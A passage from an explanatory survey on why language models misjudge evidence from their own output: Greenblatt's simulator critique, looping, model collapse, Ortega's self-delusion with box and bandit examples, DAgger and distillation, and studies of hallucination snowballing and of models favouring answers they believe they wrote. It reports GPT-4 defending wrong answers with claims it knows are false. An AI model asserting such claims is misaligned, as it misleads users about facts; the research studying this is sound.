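Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, objects that the word "simulator" suggests a single simulated world, whereas a forecast covers every writer who might have produced the text so far. After one "a", the honest forecast of 0.845 matches neither A's probability nor B's. Greenblatt's example is a news item that begins with the US senator John McCain tending bar in a seedy nightclub. An OpenAI model of the time gave a probability of about 90% that the item came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper,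 but it presumably could not identify which of the paper's writers had written it. Some defenders of the simulator reading replied in the comments that they had always meant a distribution over worlds, which narrows as the text grows.

The essay *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes generated text in which characters known for their honesty review films that don't exist. A faithful simulation of such a character would say it had never heard of the film, but a next-token predictor writes the review because a review usually follows a request for one.

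Greenblatt's second objection is that good prediction does not guarantee good generation. Suppose someone alters a model so that it always assigns 1% probability to a token that never occurs in real text, and repeats that token forever once it has appeared. This adds only 0.01 nats per token to the log loss on real text, but a generated text of 1,000 tokens will contain the token with probability 0.99996. Sampling at temperature 1 still reproduces the altered model's distribution exactly, but that distribution is far from real text over whole documents, even though it is close for each token.

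In special cases the loss need not rise at all. Suppose every real text begins with a code computed from the random passage that follows it. The code is easy to check against the passage but practically impossible to reverse, so a model that writes the code first cannot then find a matching passage. The model could detect the mismatch and write anything from that point on without raising its loss, because no training text contains a mismatch.

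Post-training complicates the simulator reading, because people mostly use models that developers have trained to play one assistant character. Anthropic has proposed a "persona selection model", in which post-training selects and refines one of the characters that the network learned to produce in pretraining. The company leaves open whether anything besides that character drives the model's behaviour.

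*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a direct test from April 2026. The experimenters trained the model on invented documents which stated that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. A network that merely predicts its character should then act on the belief anyway. Qwen3 acted on it to a moderate degree when the belief was harmless, much less when doing so would hurt the user, and not at all when the statement about its belief appeared only in the prompt.

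### Why low temperatures cause loops

Generated text sometimes repeats the same passage until it reaches the length limit. Reasoning models are especially prone to this at low temperatures, and most developers recommend temperatures high enough to avoid it. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on competition mathematics, counting a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times.

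With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4%. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would have looped no more often than the original, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. Looping was more common on hard problems, with OpenThinker3-1.5B looping on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

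They traced one cause with a version of the puzzle in which a network must find the branch that leads to a goal. The training texts were walks that took the correct next step 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. Returning is easy to learn, but a network at the junction that can't identify the correct branch among five minimizes its expected log loss by splitting the 70% evenly. Each branch then gets 14%, while returning to the start gets 30%.

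This forecast is a reasonable hedge. A program that sampled from it at T = 1 would leave the junction along some branch 70% of the time, while greedy decoding returns to the start every time. In the experiment, greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.

Raising the temperature reduces the looping but does not improve the network's estimate of which branch is correct. In a variant where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, walks sampled at T = 1 reached the goal 72% of the time and averaged 67.4 tokens. A perfect learner's walks would average 24.6 tokens and nearly always succeed within the same limit. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

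Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the training walks chose evenly among the five branches and started again after each failure. The trained network's probabilities were slightly uneven and tended to favour the same branches on each return. Under greedy decoding, the network therefore kept revisiting one or two branches and reached the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at the higher temperatures tested. The second most probable branch also stayed the same on 60% of successive visits, although greedy decoding never chose it, so these repeated preferences can't come only from the network reading its own earlier choices. Training on walks that favoured unvisited branches removed the loops entirely.

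Once a loop has begun, the probability that the model assigns to another repetition usually rises. A posterior mixture would behave the same way. Suppose that one training text in a thousand repeats itself forever, and that in the others each repetition has a 30% chance of being followed by another. After six repetitions, the weight on the endless texts has grown from 0.001 to 0.58, and the predicted probability of another repetition has grown from 0.30 to 0.71. After ten, that probability is 0.996. Sampling at temperature 1 preserves the training proportions, so about one generated text in a thousand would repeat forever. If repetition is the most probable option from the start, greedy decoding selects it every time, and the network updates on these selections as it did on "aa".

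Pipis and colleagues saw this effect when they made one in every thousand training walks loop endlessly between the start and the junction. As the greedy walks went on, the probability of returning to the start rose towards 1. Without the looping examples, it stayed roughly constant.

### Training new models on generated text

Generated text can also end up in the training data of later models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when developers train successive models on a growing share of such text. Some of the loss would occur even with exact sampling. If a writer accounts for 1% of a model's texts, a sample of 100 texts will contain none of that writer's work 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample could not reproduce it. A low temperature would remove rare writers faster. The survey *Context Collapse*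 (2026) reports findings that rare events disappear in this way, and a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% generated text can stop a model from improving with more data. It also cites critics who think the most catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups. One proposed remedy is to keep all the real text and add the generated text to it. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), researchers have proved that this keeps the error bounded in a simple statistical model, but others argue that it only delays collapse.

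## When a model takes its own words as evidence

When a program draws "3 July" from a uniform forecast for a stranger's birthday, the date enters the model's context. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so the model will give 3 July a high probability from then on, although the date still has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, in which a model treats a token it chose as evidence about a fact it had no information about when choosing. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun first described the error in 2010, in work on programs that choose actions, and the 2021 analysis extends to language models.

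### Four premises

The argument rests on four premises.

1. People's words and actions depend on things they know but the record leaves out.
2. Each recorded word or action is therefore evidence about those hidden facts, and the forecast with the lowest expected log loss uses it as such.
3. A program that draws a word from the forecast has no access to the hidden facts. Given the earlier context, the draw is independent of them.
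4. The network computes its next forecast from the tokens alone, so a drawn word has the same effect as the same word from a person who knew.

A sampled word can therefore make later forecasts more confident about the hidden facts, even though it provides no new information about them. The first three premises are hard to dispute for most text. The fourth is less certain, because a text may contain signs of who wrote it.

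### The prize and the frog

In the simplest example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't state the arrangement in advance.

The model works perfectly as a predictor of the expert. It gives each box a probability of ½ of being the expert's choice. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

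Now a program uses the model to choose a box. It samples box 1 from the model's forecast and adds that choice to the context. This context is identical to the one in which the expert opened box 1, so the model again gives a prize probability 1, although the true chance is ½. If the program had sampled box 2, the model would have given a prize there probability 1 as well. The first forecast was correct and the program sampled from it exactly, so the error comes entirely from using the sampled choice as evidence of where the prize is.

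*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a stock trader whose private information always leads to a profit. A model that imitates the trader without that information buys or sells at random and forecasts a profit either way.

### Conditioning and intervening

The theory of causation distinguishes conditioning on an action from intervening on it. Conditioning means looking only at the recorded cases in which the action occurred. Intervening means working out what would follow if something outside the system set the action, whatever the hidden facts were. Judea Pearl writes an intervention as do(a), using what is called the do-operator. Esanu's *Scrutinizing the foundations* cites Pearl's definition of confounding as anything that makes conditioning and intervening give different answers. Here the confounder is the arrangement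 of the boxes, which affects both the expert's choice and the result.

Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the observation that follows. Conditioning gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

and intervening gives

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The formulas differ only in the term P(a | θ), the probability that someone who knew θ would take action a. That term belongs in the calculation if such a person acted. If a program drew the action without knowing θ, the probability of the draw is the same for every θ, so it cancels.

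In the box problem, P(a | θ) is 1 if the prize is in the chosen box and 0 otherwise. This term alone raises the forecast chance of a prize from ½ to 1. Without it, each arrangement keeps a weight of ½, and the forecast stays at ½.

The observation counts as evidence in both formulas. When the program opens box 1 and finds a frog, intervening gives the correct answer, that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning gives no answer, because the expert never finds a frog and so both arrangements get a weight of zero. Ortega and colleagues compare the distinction to a theory of why people can't tickle themselves. In that theory, the brain sends its sensory areas a copy of each motor command so that they can discount the resulting sensations.

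### A bandit with five arms

A multi-armed bandit is a gambling machine with several levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. Ortega and colleagues use a version with five arms, each equally likely to be the best. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

A program imitates this expert without knowing the best arm. The table shows how a single pull changes the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any other given arm, is the best one.

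| Result of the pull | Factor from the choice | Factor from the payout | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 6 | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| Does not pay | 6 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/3 |

Under conditioning, even a failed pull doubles the odds in favour of the arm, so one failure on the first pull raises the arm's weight from 0.20 to 0.33. Under intervening, the same failure lowers the weight to 0.08.

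Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Conditioning settled on a wrong arm in two of its runs, while intervening found the best arm in all three. In one conditioning run, the program pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and got five payouts. It never tried arm 1, which was the best. By the conditioning formula, arm 3 was then about 31 billion times as likely to be the best as arm 1, although the payouts alone favoured arm 1 by about 20,000 to one.

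Three runs of each kind can only illustrate the argument, but later studies tested it on a larger scale. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks to imitate the expert on the same bandit, with fresh demonstrations for every update and 100 rounds per game. Averaged over ten training runs, the networks' probability of choosing the best arm closely followed the exact conditioning formula. The networks so predicted the expert's games well, but they did much worse than the expert when they played the games themselves.

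In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. They ran 100 trials of 2,000 rounds on five-armed bandits. Intervening matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Conditioning succeeded for some settings and failed for others, with sharp boundaries between them. In a failing case, the program picked an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it had a one-in-five chance of being right.

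### The link to Thompson sampling

The intervening policy is a form of Thompson sampling, a method for choosing under uncertainty that William Thompson proposed in 1933. In each round, the program draws a hypothesis about which arm is best, using the current weights as probabilities, and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. It then discards the hypothesis and updates the weights using only the payout.

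Like Thompson sampling, a deluded program acts on a guess, but it then treats its own action as evidence when it updates its weights for the next round. In the bandit, if the first pull is of arm 3 and yields no reward, Thompson sampling draws the hypothesis "arm 3 is best" 8% of the time in the next round, while the deluded program gives that hypothesis a weight of 33%.

Thompson sampling therefore keeps trying other arms until the payouts make clear which is best. Ortega and colleagues note that its policy converges to the expert's under broad conditions. Vuorio and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily the fastest way to learn, because finding the hidden fact quickly may require exploratory actions that no informed expert would take.

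The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes a related failure in conversation. Someone who knows a fact has no reason to ask about it, so a model that imitates this person rarely asks either, even when it doesn't know the fact. It guesses instead, then continues as confidently as if it had observed the answer. The essay stresses that this failure gives no warning. The same problem arises when the model lacks a skill. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it imitates will use a calculator too rarely, even if it sees the same text they do.

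### One drawn word in a dialogue

Ortega and colleagues apply the formula to a conversation in which a person supplies the first and third words and a language model supplies the second. Here θ stands for whatever the person knows or intends that isn't in the text. The correct weights for forecasting the fourth word are

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

The term for the word the model drew, P(x₂ | θ, x₁), is missing. But x₂ still appears in the term for the third word, because the person who wrote that word may be responding to x₂. So a person's objection to the model's word is evidence about θ, even though the model's word isn't.

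Suppose the person is one of the two writers from the earlier example and begins with "a", so the weight on writer A rises to 0.931. The program then draws "b", and the person adds another "b". If the program conditions on "abb" as the work of one writer, it gives a probability of 0.214 that the person's next letter is "a". If it intervenes, it counts only the person's own "a" and "b" as evidence. These two letters cancel out, so the weight on A returns to 0.60 and the probability is 0.58.

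Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that offers cheeseburgers. When it is told that the menu has only tacos, it agrees, but it offers cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. They argue that this happens because the assistant's own sentences enter the context as ordinary evidence.

### When a drawn token is evidence

Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the model's distribution over texts exactly. In the box problem, all the expert's records end with a prize in the chosen box, so a program that draws both the choice and the result will always write that ending too. The model's delusion leads to an error only when the result comes from a real box.

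The martingale property doesn't prevent the error either. The forecasts for box 1 after the draw still average ½. But each forecast is made with certainty, and it is wrong half the time because the draw is unrelated to where the prize is.

Whether a model should update on a token it has drawn depends on what the token would be evidence about. In fiction, the text itself settles the unknown. If a program draws "Maria" as a detective's name, that is the detective's name, and later sentences should use it. The same is true when the two-writer model composes a text from nothing. There is no real writer to be wrong about, so raising the weight on A to 0.931 after drawing an "a" keeps the text consistent. Ortega and colleagues describe a version of the box problem in which conditioning and intervening agree because the choice comes first and determines where the prize goes.

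Facts such as a birthday, the contents of a box or a user's intentions are fixed before the program samples any tokens. Updating on a token is right only if its source had information about such a fact beyond what the rest of the context reveals. A user's statement or a database's output can meet this condition, but a token sampled from the model's own forecast can't, even if the forecast is well informed. If a model gives a date a probability of 0.3 and the program samples that date, the probability should stay at 0.3, because the information behind the forecast was available before the draw.

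Written reasoning is a partial exception. When a network computes an intermediate result and writes it down, later steps can use the result instead of repeating the work. The written result is then a record of a computation and not just a guess. It is as trustworthy as that computation, which may make it less trustworthy than the same result in a textbook.

An agent's choice can also be evidence about similar agents. If two copies of a program face the same decision, one copy's choice is evidence about the other's, even though it doesn't cause it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that also predict their own actions, so that they can account for other agents predicting them. Such agents are harder to analyse. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found few useful guarantees about how an idealised agent acts when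 it models its own actions in the same way as its observations, and therefore studied the worst case.

### Does the error correct itself?

Ortega and colleagues accept that many applications may suffer little from self-delusion, because observations often reveal the hidden fact. In the bandit, this depends on how informative the payouts are. Suppose nearly all the weight is on a wrong arm, so that the program imitates an expert who favours that arm. Each round, the program's own choices add an average of 0.90 nats to the log odds of this arm against the best one, while the payouts remove 0.38, so the error grows. If the best arm paid 90% of the time and the others 10%, the payouts would remove 1.23 nats, and the program would eventually abandon the wrong arm. A small change in the noise can therefore determine whether the program corrects its error, which helps explain the sharp boundaries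 that Swamy and colleagues found.

Vuorio and colleagues also found that conditioning matched the expert only where the expert's choices were noisier than the environment. Conditioning does worst when the expert is nearly deterministic and the feedback is unreliable. Factual writing comes close to this case, because informed writers seldom vary their answers and a model that writes a long answer without interruption gets no feedback.

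The model might also recognise its own tokens and discount them. Suppose the context in the box problem implies a probability r that an uninformed guesser, rather than the expert, opened box 1. The probability that the box holds the prize is then 1 − r/2. At r = 0.9 this is 0.55, so a model that could reliably identify guesses would avoid most of the delusion while conditioning in the ordinary way.

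To learn this, the model needs training text in which guesses are recognisable and their results appear. It can't learn this from records of an expert who never guesses. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a token and its intervened version as two different symbols. With three binary tokens, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64, and the model has to learn the right forecast for each. Chat formats already mark which turns the assistant wrote, but these markers only help if the network has learned to use them during training.

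More data of the same kind, or a larger network trained on it, doesn't help. As the networks of Vuorio and colleagues improved, they came closer to the conditioning formula, which produces the delusion. A longer memory can make the problem worse. Swamy and colleagues trained imitators to control a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, but the imitators saw only whether the robot was above or below it. Imitators that could see the last five time steps did worse on average than those that saw only the current one. The added history contained their own past actions, which they tended to repeat. Engineers had already reported that imitators in self-driving cars repeat their last steering or braking action.

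### Asking the expert afterwards

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. The training program draws a hidden fact and shows it to the expert but not to the model. At each step, the model forecasts what the expert would do, and the program samples an action from that forecast and carries it out. The expert then says what they would have done in the same situation. The program computes the forecast's log loss on the expert's answer, then discards the answer, so only the model's own action enters the history.

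This works because, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast for a given history is the average of the expert's answers across training episodes with that history. The model drew its actions without knowing the hidden fact, so only the observations in the history are evidence about it, and the average therefore uses the intervening weights. In the box problem, if the program has chosen box 1 but not yet opened it, the expert names each of the two boxes half the time, so the model learns to keep its forecast at ½.

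The model learns to predict observations in the usual way, from what happens after its own actions. A language model would need both kinds of training for every token, because the same word can come from a user or the model.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, asks an expert for answers in a similar way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced it for a different problem, in which an imitator that makes a small mistake may reach a situation the expert never encountered and make more mistakes there. If the imitator errs with probability ε at each of T steps of the expert's path, the extra cost can grow as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that bound is 100 mistakes, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 steps.

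DAgger runs the current imitator, has an expert label the right action in each situation the imitator reaches, adds those labels to the training data and trains again. The extra loss then grows roughly in proportion to T. If the expert can recover from each mistake in at most two steps, the bound in the same example is about two. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train programs to steer a racing kart and play Super Mario Bros.

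An imitator that predicted the expert perfectly would make few of the mistakes DAgger was originally meant to correct. It would still suffer from self-delusion, which comes from the hidden fact and not from imperfect learning. DAgger can correct both problems because it trains the imitator on histories that contain its own actions. Vuorio and colleagues found that, in three simulated control tasks, DAgger brought imitators close to the performance of imitators trained with the hidden fact. Swamy and colleagues note that counterfactual teaching under log loss is equivalent to Forward, an earlier algorithm by Ross and Bagnell that trains a separate policy for each step.

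### Why recordings are not enough

A trainer who has only recordings can't ask the expert new questions. If the expert opens box 2 in a recording but the program draws box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after opening box 1. The trainer could switch to a recording that starts with box 1, but in all of those the prize is in box 1. Matching recordings to the draw therefore brings the delusion back. More recordings don't help, because in every one the expert chose the box knowing where the prize was.

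Vuorio and colleagues proved that recordings are sufficient under stronger assumptions: there are infinitely many recordings, each is infinitely long, the hidden fact stays fixed within each one, and every action occurs infinitely often in every situation. In the bandit, the expert sometimes pulls each of the wrong arms, so a long enough recording shows how often each arm pays. The trainer can then match the model's experience to recordings by their payouts, ignoring the choices. This is impossible in the box problem because the expert never opens the wrong box.

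Their practical method replaces most of these assumptions with trial and error. The model explores the environment, learns to infer the hidden fact from the effects of its actions, and then uses that ability to interpret the expert's recordings. Without querying the expert, the method matched DAgger in two of the three control tasks and came close in the third.

More recent work considers hidden facts that are harder to determine. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates what only the expert sees from noise that nobody sees. In its example, an airline sets ticket prices using profit margins that are missing from the data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also allows the hidden facts to change during an episode.

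### Retraining on real outcomes

Counterfactual teaching requires an expert, but Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also correct its forecasts by training on the results of its own actions. In the box problem, half of the model's random choices reveal a frog. Training on those results teaches the model that its own choice has a ½ chance of a prize. For this to work, the trainer must observe the results and draw the hidden fact independently of the model's choice each time.

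One test of this used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches were the same in every game, and those of the other five changed at random between games. The expert knew the whole code and always opened the lock within 15 moves. A small transformer trained on the expert's games could learn only the ten fixed settings. After guessing the other five, it wrongly predicted that the lock would open.

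Training the network on its own games, with the true results, reduced a measure of this error from 1.386 to 0.177. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the retraining mainly corrected its forecasts and improved its choices only slightly. A network trained on random play, without any expert games, opened 0.05% of the locks.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error that concerns future actions instead of hidden facts. Suppose players choose a heart or a diamond in each of three rounds. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Three diamonds always win, but any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model trained on their games and asked for the first move of a winning game therefore chooses a heart two thirds of the time. It favors a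 heart because the random players usually lost after starting with a diamond, even though the model itself, if asked for winning moves throughout, would always follow a first diamond with two more.

Repeatedly retraining the model on the games it wins corrects this. The chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues proved that the process converges to an optimal policy in games with finitely many states, actions and steps, if the starting policy gives every action some probability. When a small model moved first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83.

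They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback works partly by reducing both errors, but they left tests on full-scale language models for later. Esanu is more doubtful, arguing that such training does not explicitly address confounding. Whether it helps depends largely on what information the people or programs assigning rewards have. A rater who checks "3 July" against a reliable source and marks it wrong provides the outcome that retraining needs, but one who can't check it may reward an answer because it sounds confident.

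### Teachers that know the answer

Some language-model training now resembles counterfactual teaching. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and a teacher model forecasts the next token at each position. Training then adjusts the student's forecasts towards the teacher's. *PAST* (2026) describes a version in which both are the same model, but only the teacher's context contains extra information about the task, such as a worked solution.

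The usual loss is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the teacher's forecasts to the student's, on text the student wrote. For a given response, the student's best forecast is therefore an average of the teacher's forecasts over the possible hidden information. The student wrote its response without that information, so the response doesn't change the weights in the average, which are the intervening weights, as in counterfactual teaching.

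This removes the reason for self-delusion but doesn't teach the student to find out what it doesn't know. Suppose a player in the box problem could pay a small fee to look inside a box first. An informed teacher would never pay it, so the student would learn to guess without looking. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, discusses a proof that imitating a better-informed teacher can produce poor policies for a similar reason. It considers extra information safe when the student could work it out from its own context, and harmful when the student would have to assume or memorise it.

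Other work reports related problems. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) calls matching a teacher that has information the student cannot see "structurally ill-posed" and warns that this information can leak into the student's behaviour and make long training unstable. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites findings that a teacher with a detailed context can make the student express uncertainty and check its work less often.

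Counterfactual teaching also assumes that the expert gives good answers in situations the student created. A human expert may do so, but a teacher model can fail. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) cites studies in which a teacher's guidance was unreliable on text the student had written, even though the teacher did well on its own text. The paper's method trains the teacher and student together, which brought their forecasts closer and gave higher average accuracy than the other distillation methods in the paper's tests.

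## Evidence that language models build on their own mistakes

In early 2023, GPT-4 often answered a question wrongly, supported the answer with a false claim, and then rejected that claim in a new conversation. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) documented this behaviour and named it hallucination snowballing.

They used 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 one-way flights connected two cities. Every number was prime, and no such senator or route existed, so defending a wrong answer required a false claim that was easy to check. GPT-4 stated, for instance, that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9685.)

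GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.9%. The researchers then asked the same model about each supporting claim in a new conversation, for example whether 13 divides 9677. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false claims as false, and ChatGPT 67%. A general habit of answering "no" could make a model deny both that 9677 is prime and that 13 divides it, but it can't explain the wrong answers about senators and flights, which were "yes".

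In more than 95% of responses, the first token was "Yes" or "No". A transformer probably cannot test a large number for primality in one pass, so that token is partly a guess. People who write "No" have usually found a factor, which they usually state next. If the model writes "No" when the number is prime, any factor it names will be wrong, and it can only continue accurately by retracting its answer.

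Prompting the models to reason step by step before answering removed the errors about senators and reduced them to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, about 95% of its responses contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when shown it separately. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

### Four explanations

Self-delusion would explain these results, because the model would be treating its own guess as if someone who knew the answer had written it. But at least three other explanations are possible.

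Exposure bias is a form of the problem that DAgger was designed to correct. The network trains on contexts that people wrote, so its predictions may be poor in contexts that contain its own errors. Unlike self-delusion, this problem would disappear when sampling at a temperature of 1 if the network had learned its training distribution perfectly.

Language models may also build on their mistakes because they have learned to be consistent. People seldom contradict themselves in the middle of an answer, and the polished responses used in post-training contain even fewer contradictions. A model could learn from these examples to stay consistent with its earlier statements without becoming more confident that they are true.

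The last is shared difficulty. A model that knows little about a topic will make several errors about it, and they will appear together even if none influences the others.

In new conversations, the models could recognize most of the false claims that Zhang and colleagues studied as false, so shared difficulty is an unlikely explanation for those claims. But starting a new conversation removed the earlier answer, changed the form of the question and hid who had made the claim. Later experiments varied some of these factors separately.

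### Whose answer it was

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them a chance to change their answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose what it advised.

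Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden from it and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice was hidden, the model had no new information, so its confidence should not have changed. It almost didn't when the answer was hidden, but when the answer was visible, the model never changed it and its confidence in it rose by an average of 0.21.

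In an easier task, saying which of two numbers is even, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model corrected 74.5% of these replacements but changed only 8.8% of its own answers, so it wasn't simply copying whatever answer it saw. It also still preferred a visible answer when the cities were invented and their latitudes appeared in the prompt, so the preference doesn't depend on the answer being in the context while the relevant facts are stored in the network.

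The preference disappeared when the prompt said that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden.

Someone trying to judge the facts should do the opposite, since another model's answer might contain new information and their own can't. But the pattern makes sense for a network that forecasts what a speaker will write, because a speaker's earlier answer is better evidence of what that speaker will say next than of what someone else will say. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens after "My final answer is:", which are forecasts of this kind. Learned consistency therefore explains the result more easily than a mistaken belief about the city, since that belief should also have arisen when the answer came from another model.

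Gemma changed its answer more often when that answer was hidden from it. Opposing advice reversed 85% of its answers when they were hidden and 39% when they were visible. With the answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted each of the four options for a multiple-choice question into either the assistant's turn or the user's message, so the model did not choose the answer itself. They then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. They measured its confidence from the probability of the token "true", from a percentage it stated, and from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn rather than the user's message. The first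 four columns of figures are averages over six open models. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Measure of confidence | MMLU | MMLU without options | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | GPT-5.2 on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 16.5 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 | 19.6 | 13.5 | 10.9 | 22.2 |

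On MMLU, three of every four inserted answers were wrong. Both versions of a prompt used the same question and answer, so the gap in confidence cannot be explained by the question's difficulty or by the model having favoured the answer when it wrote it. Attributing the answer to the model changed its confidence, though the slight difference in wording, "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, may have contributed. The size of the effect varied, and for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU it was only 1.5 and 2.5 points on the two stated measures.

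Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total was 135% to 243% when the answers were in the user's message and 198% to 315% when they were in the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest asking about a model's answer as if the user had supplied it. On MMLU, this reduced the average expected calibration error by 10 to 26 percentage points.

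In both experiments, the chat models gave their own words more weight than a person's, when they should have given them less. This complicates the theory of self-delusion, which assumes that a network gives both the same weight.

### Errors inserted into a long task

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. If its accuracy were a constant 99% per turn, the chance of a mistake would not reach half until about 69 turns.

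To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They checked only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an earlier wrong total did not count against it. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models were more accurate when a long history was entirely correct, and the largest were nearly perfect, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

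The researchers controlled the error rate, so the result can't be explained by earlier and later turns both being difficult. It also doesn't require a false belief about the dictionary, which remained in the context. The earlier mistakes are evidence of how careless the speaker is. Suppose that 99% of speakers make a mistake on 1% of turns, and the other 1%, who are careless, make a mistake on 30%. Before the first turn, the chance of a mistake is 1.3%. After ten turns with two mistakes, the probability that the speaker is careless has risen from 1% to 36%, and the predicted chance of another mistake is 11.5%. Predicting more mistakes would be a good forecast of what the speaker will write, but it makes the model worse at keeping a total. Exposure bias may also contribute, since long records full of arithmetic mistakes are presumably rare in training text.

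Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect, but telling models to check their answers did not fully eliminate it. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where they reason before each answer, were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers, so they may have avoided the problem by ignoring the errors instead of correcting them.

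The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that only added 1 each turn stayed accurate where the running total failed.

Models also differ in how errors affect them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) correlates models' accuracy on individual problems without errors in the context with their accuracy on the same problems with errors. With two earlier errors by the assistant, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. For Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.30 with two errors to about zero with ten. A low correlation means that a model's success on a problem in a clean context poorly predicts its success after errors, but it doesn't measure how far accuracy falls.

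### Do false claims multiply faster in bigger models?

In July 2026, Kushal Chakrabarti reported in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that one false claim makes another more likely, and that this effect is stronger in bigger models. Qwen3 models with thinking mode off wrote long answers to factual prompts from LongFact++, and a version of Claude with web search checked each claim. The table covers only responses that contained both true and false claims. Relative risk is the share of claims that are false after a false claim, divided by the share that are false after a true claim.

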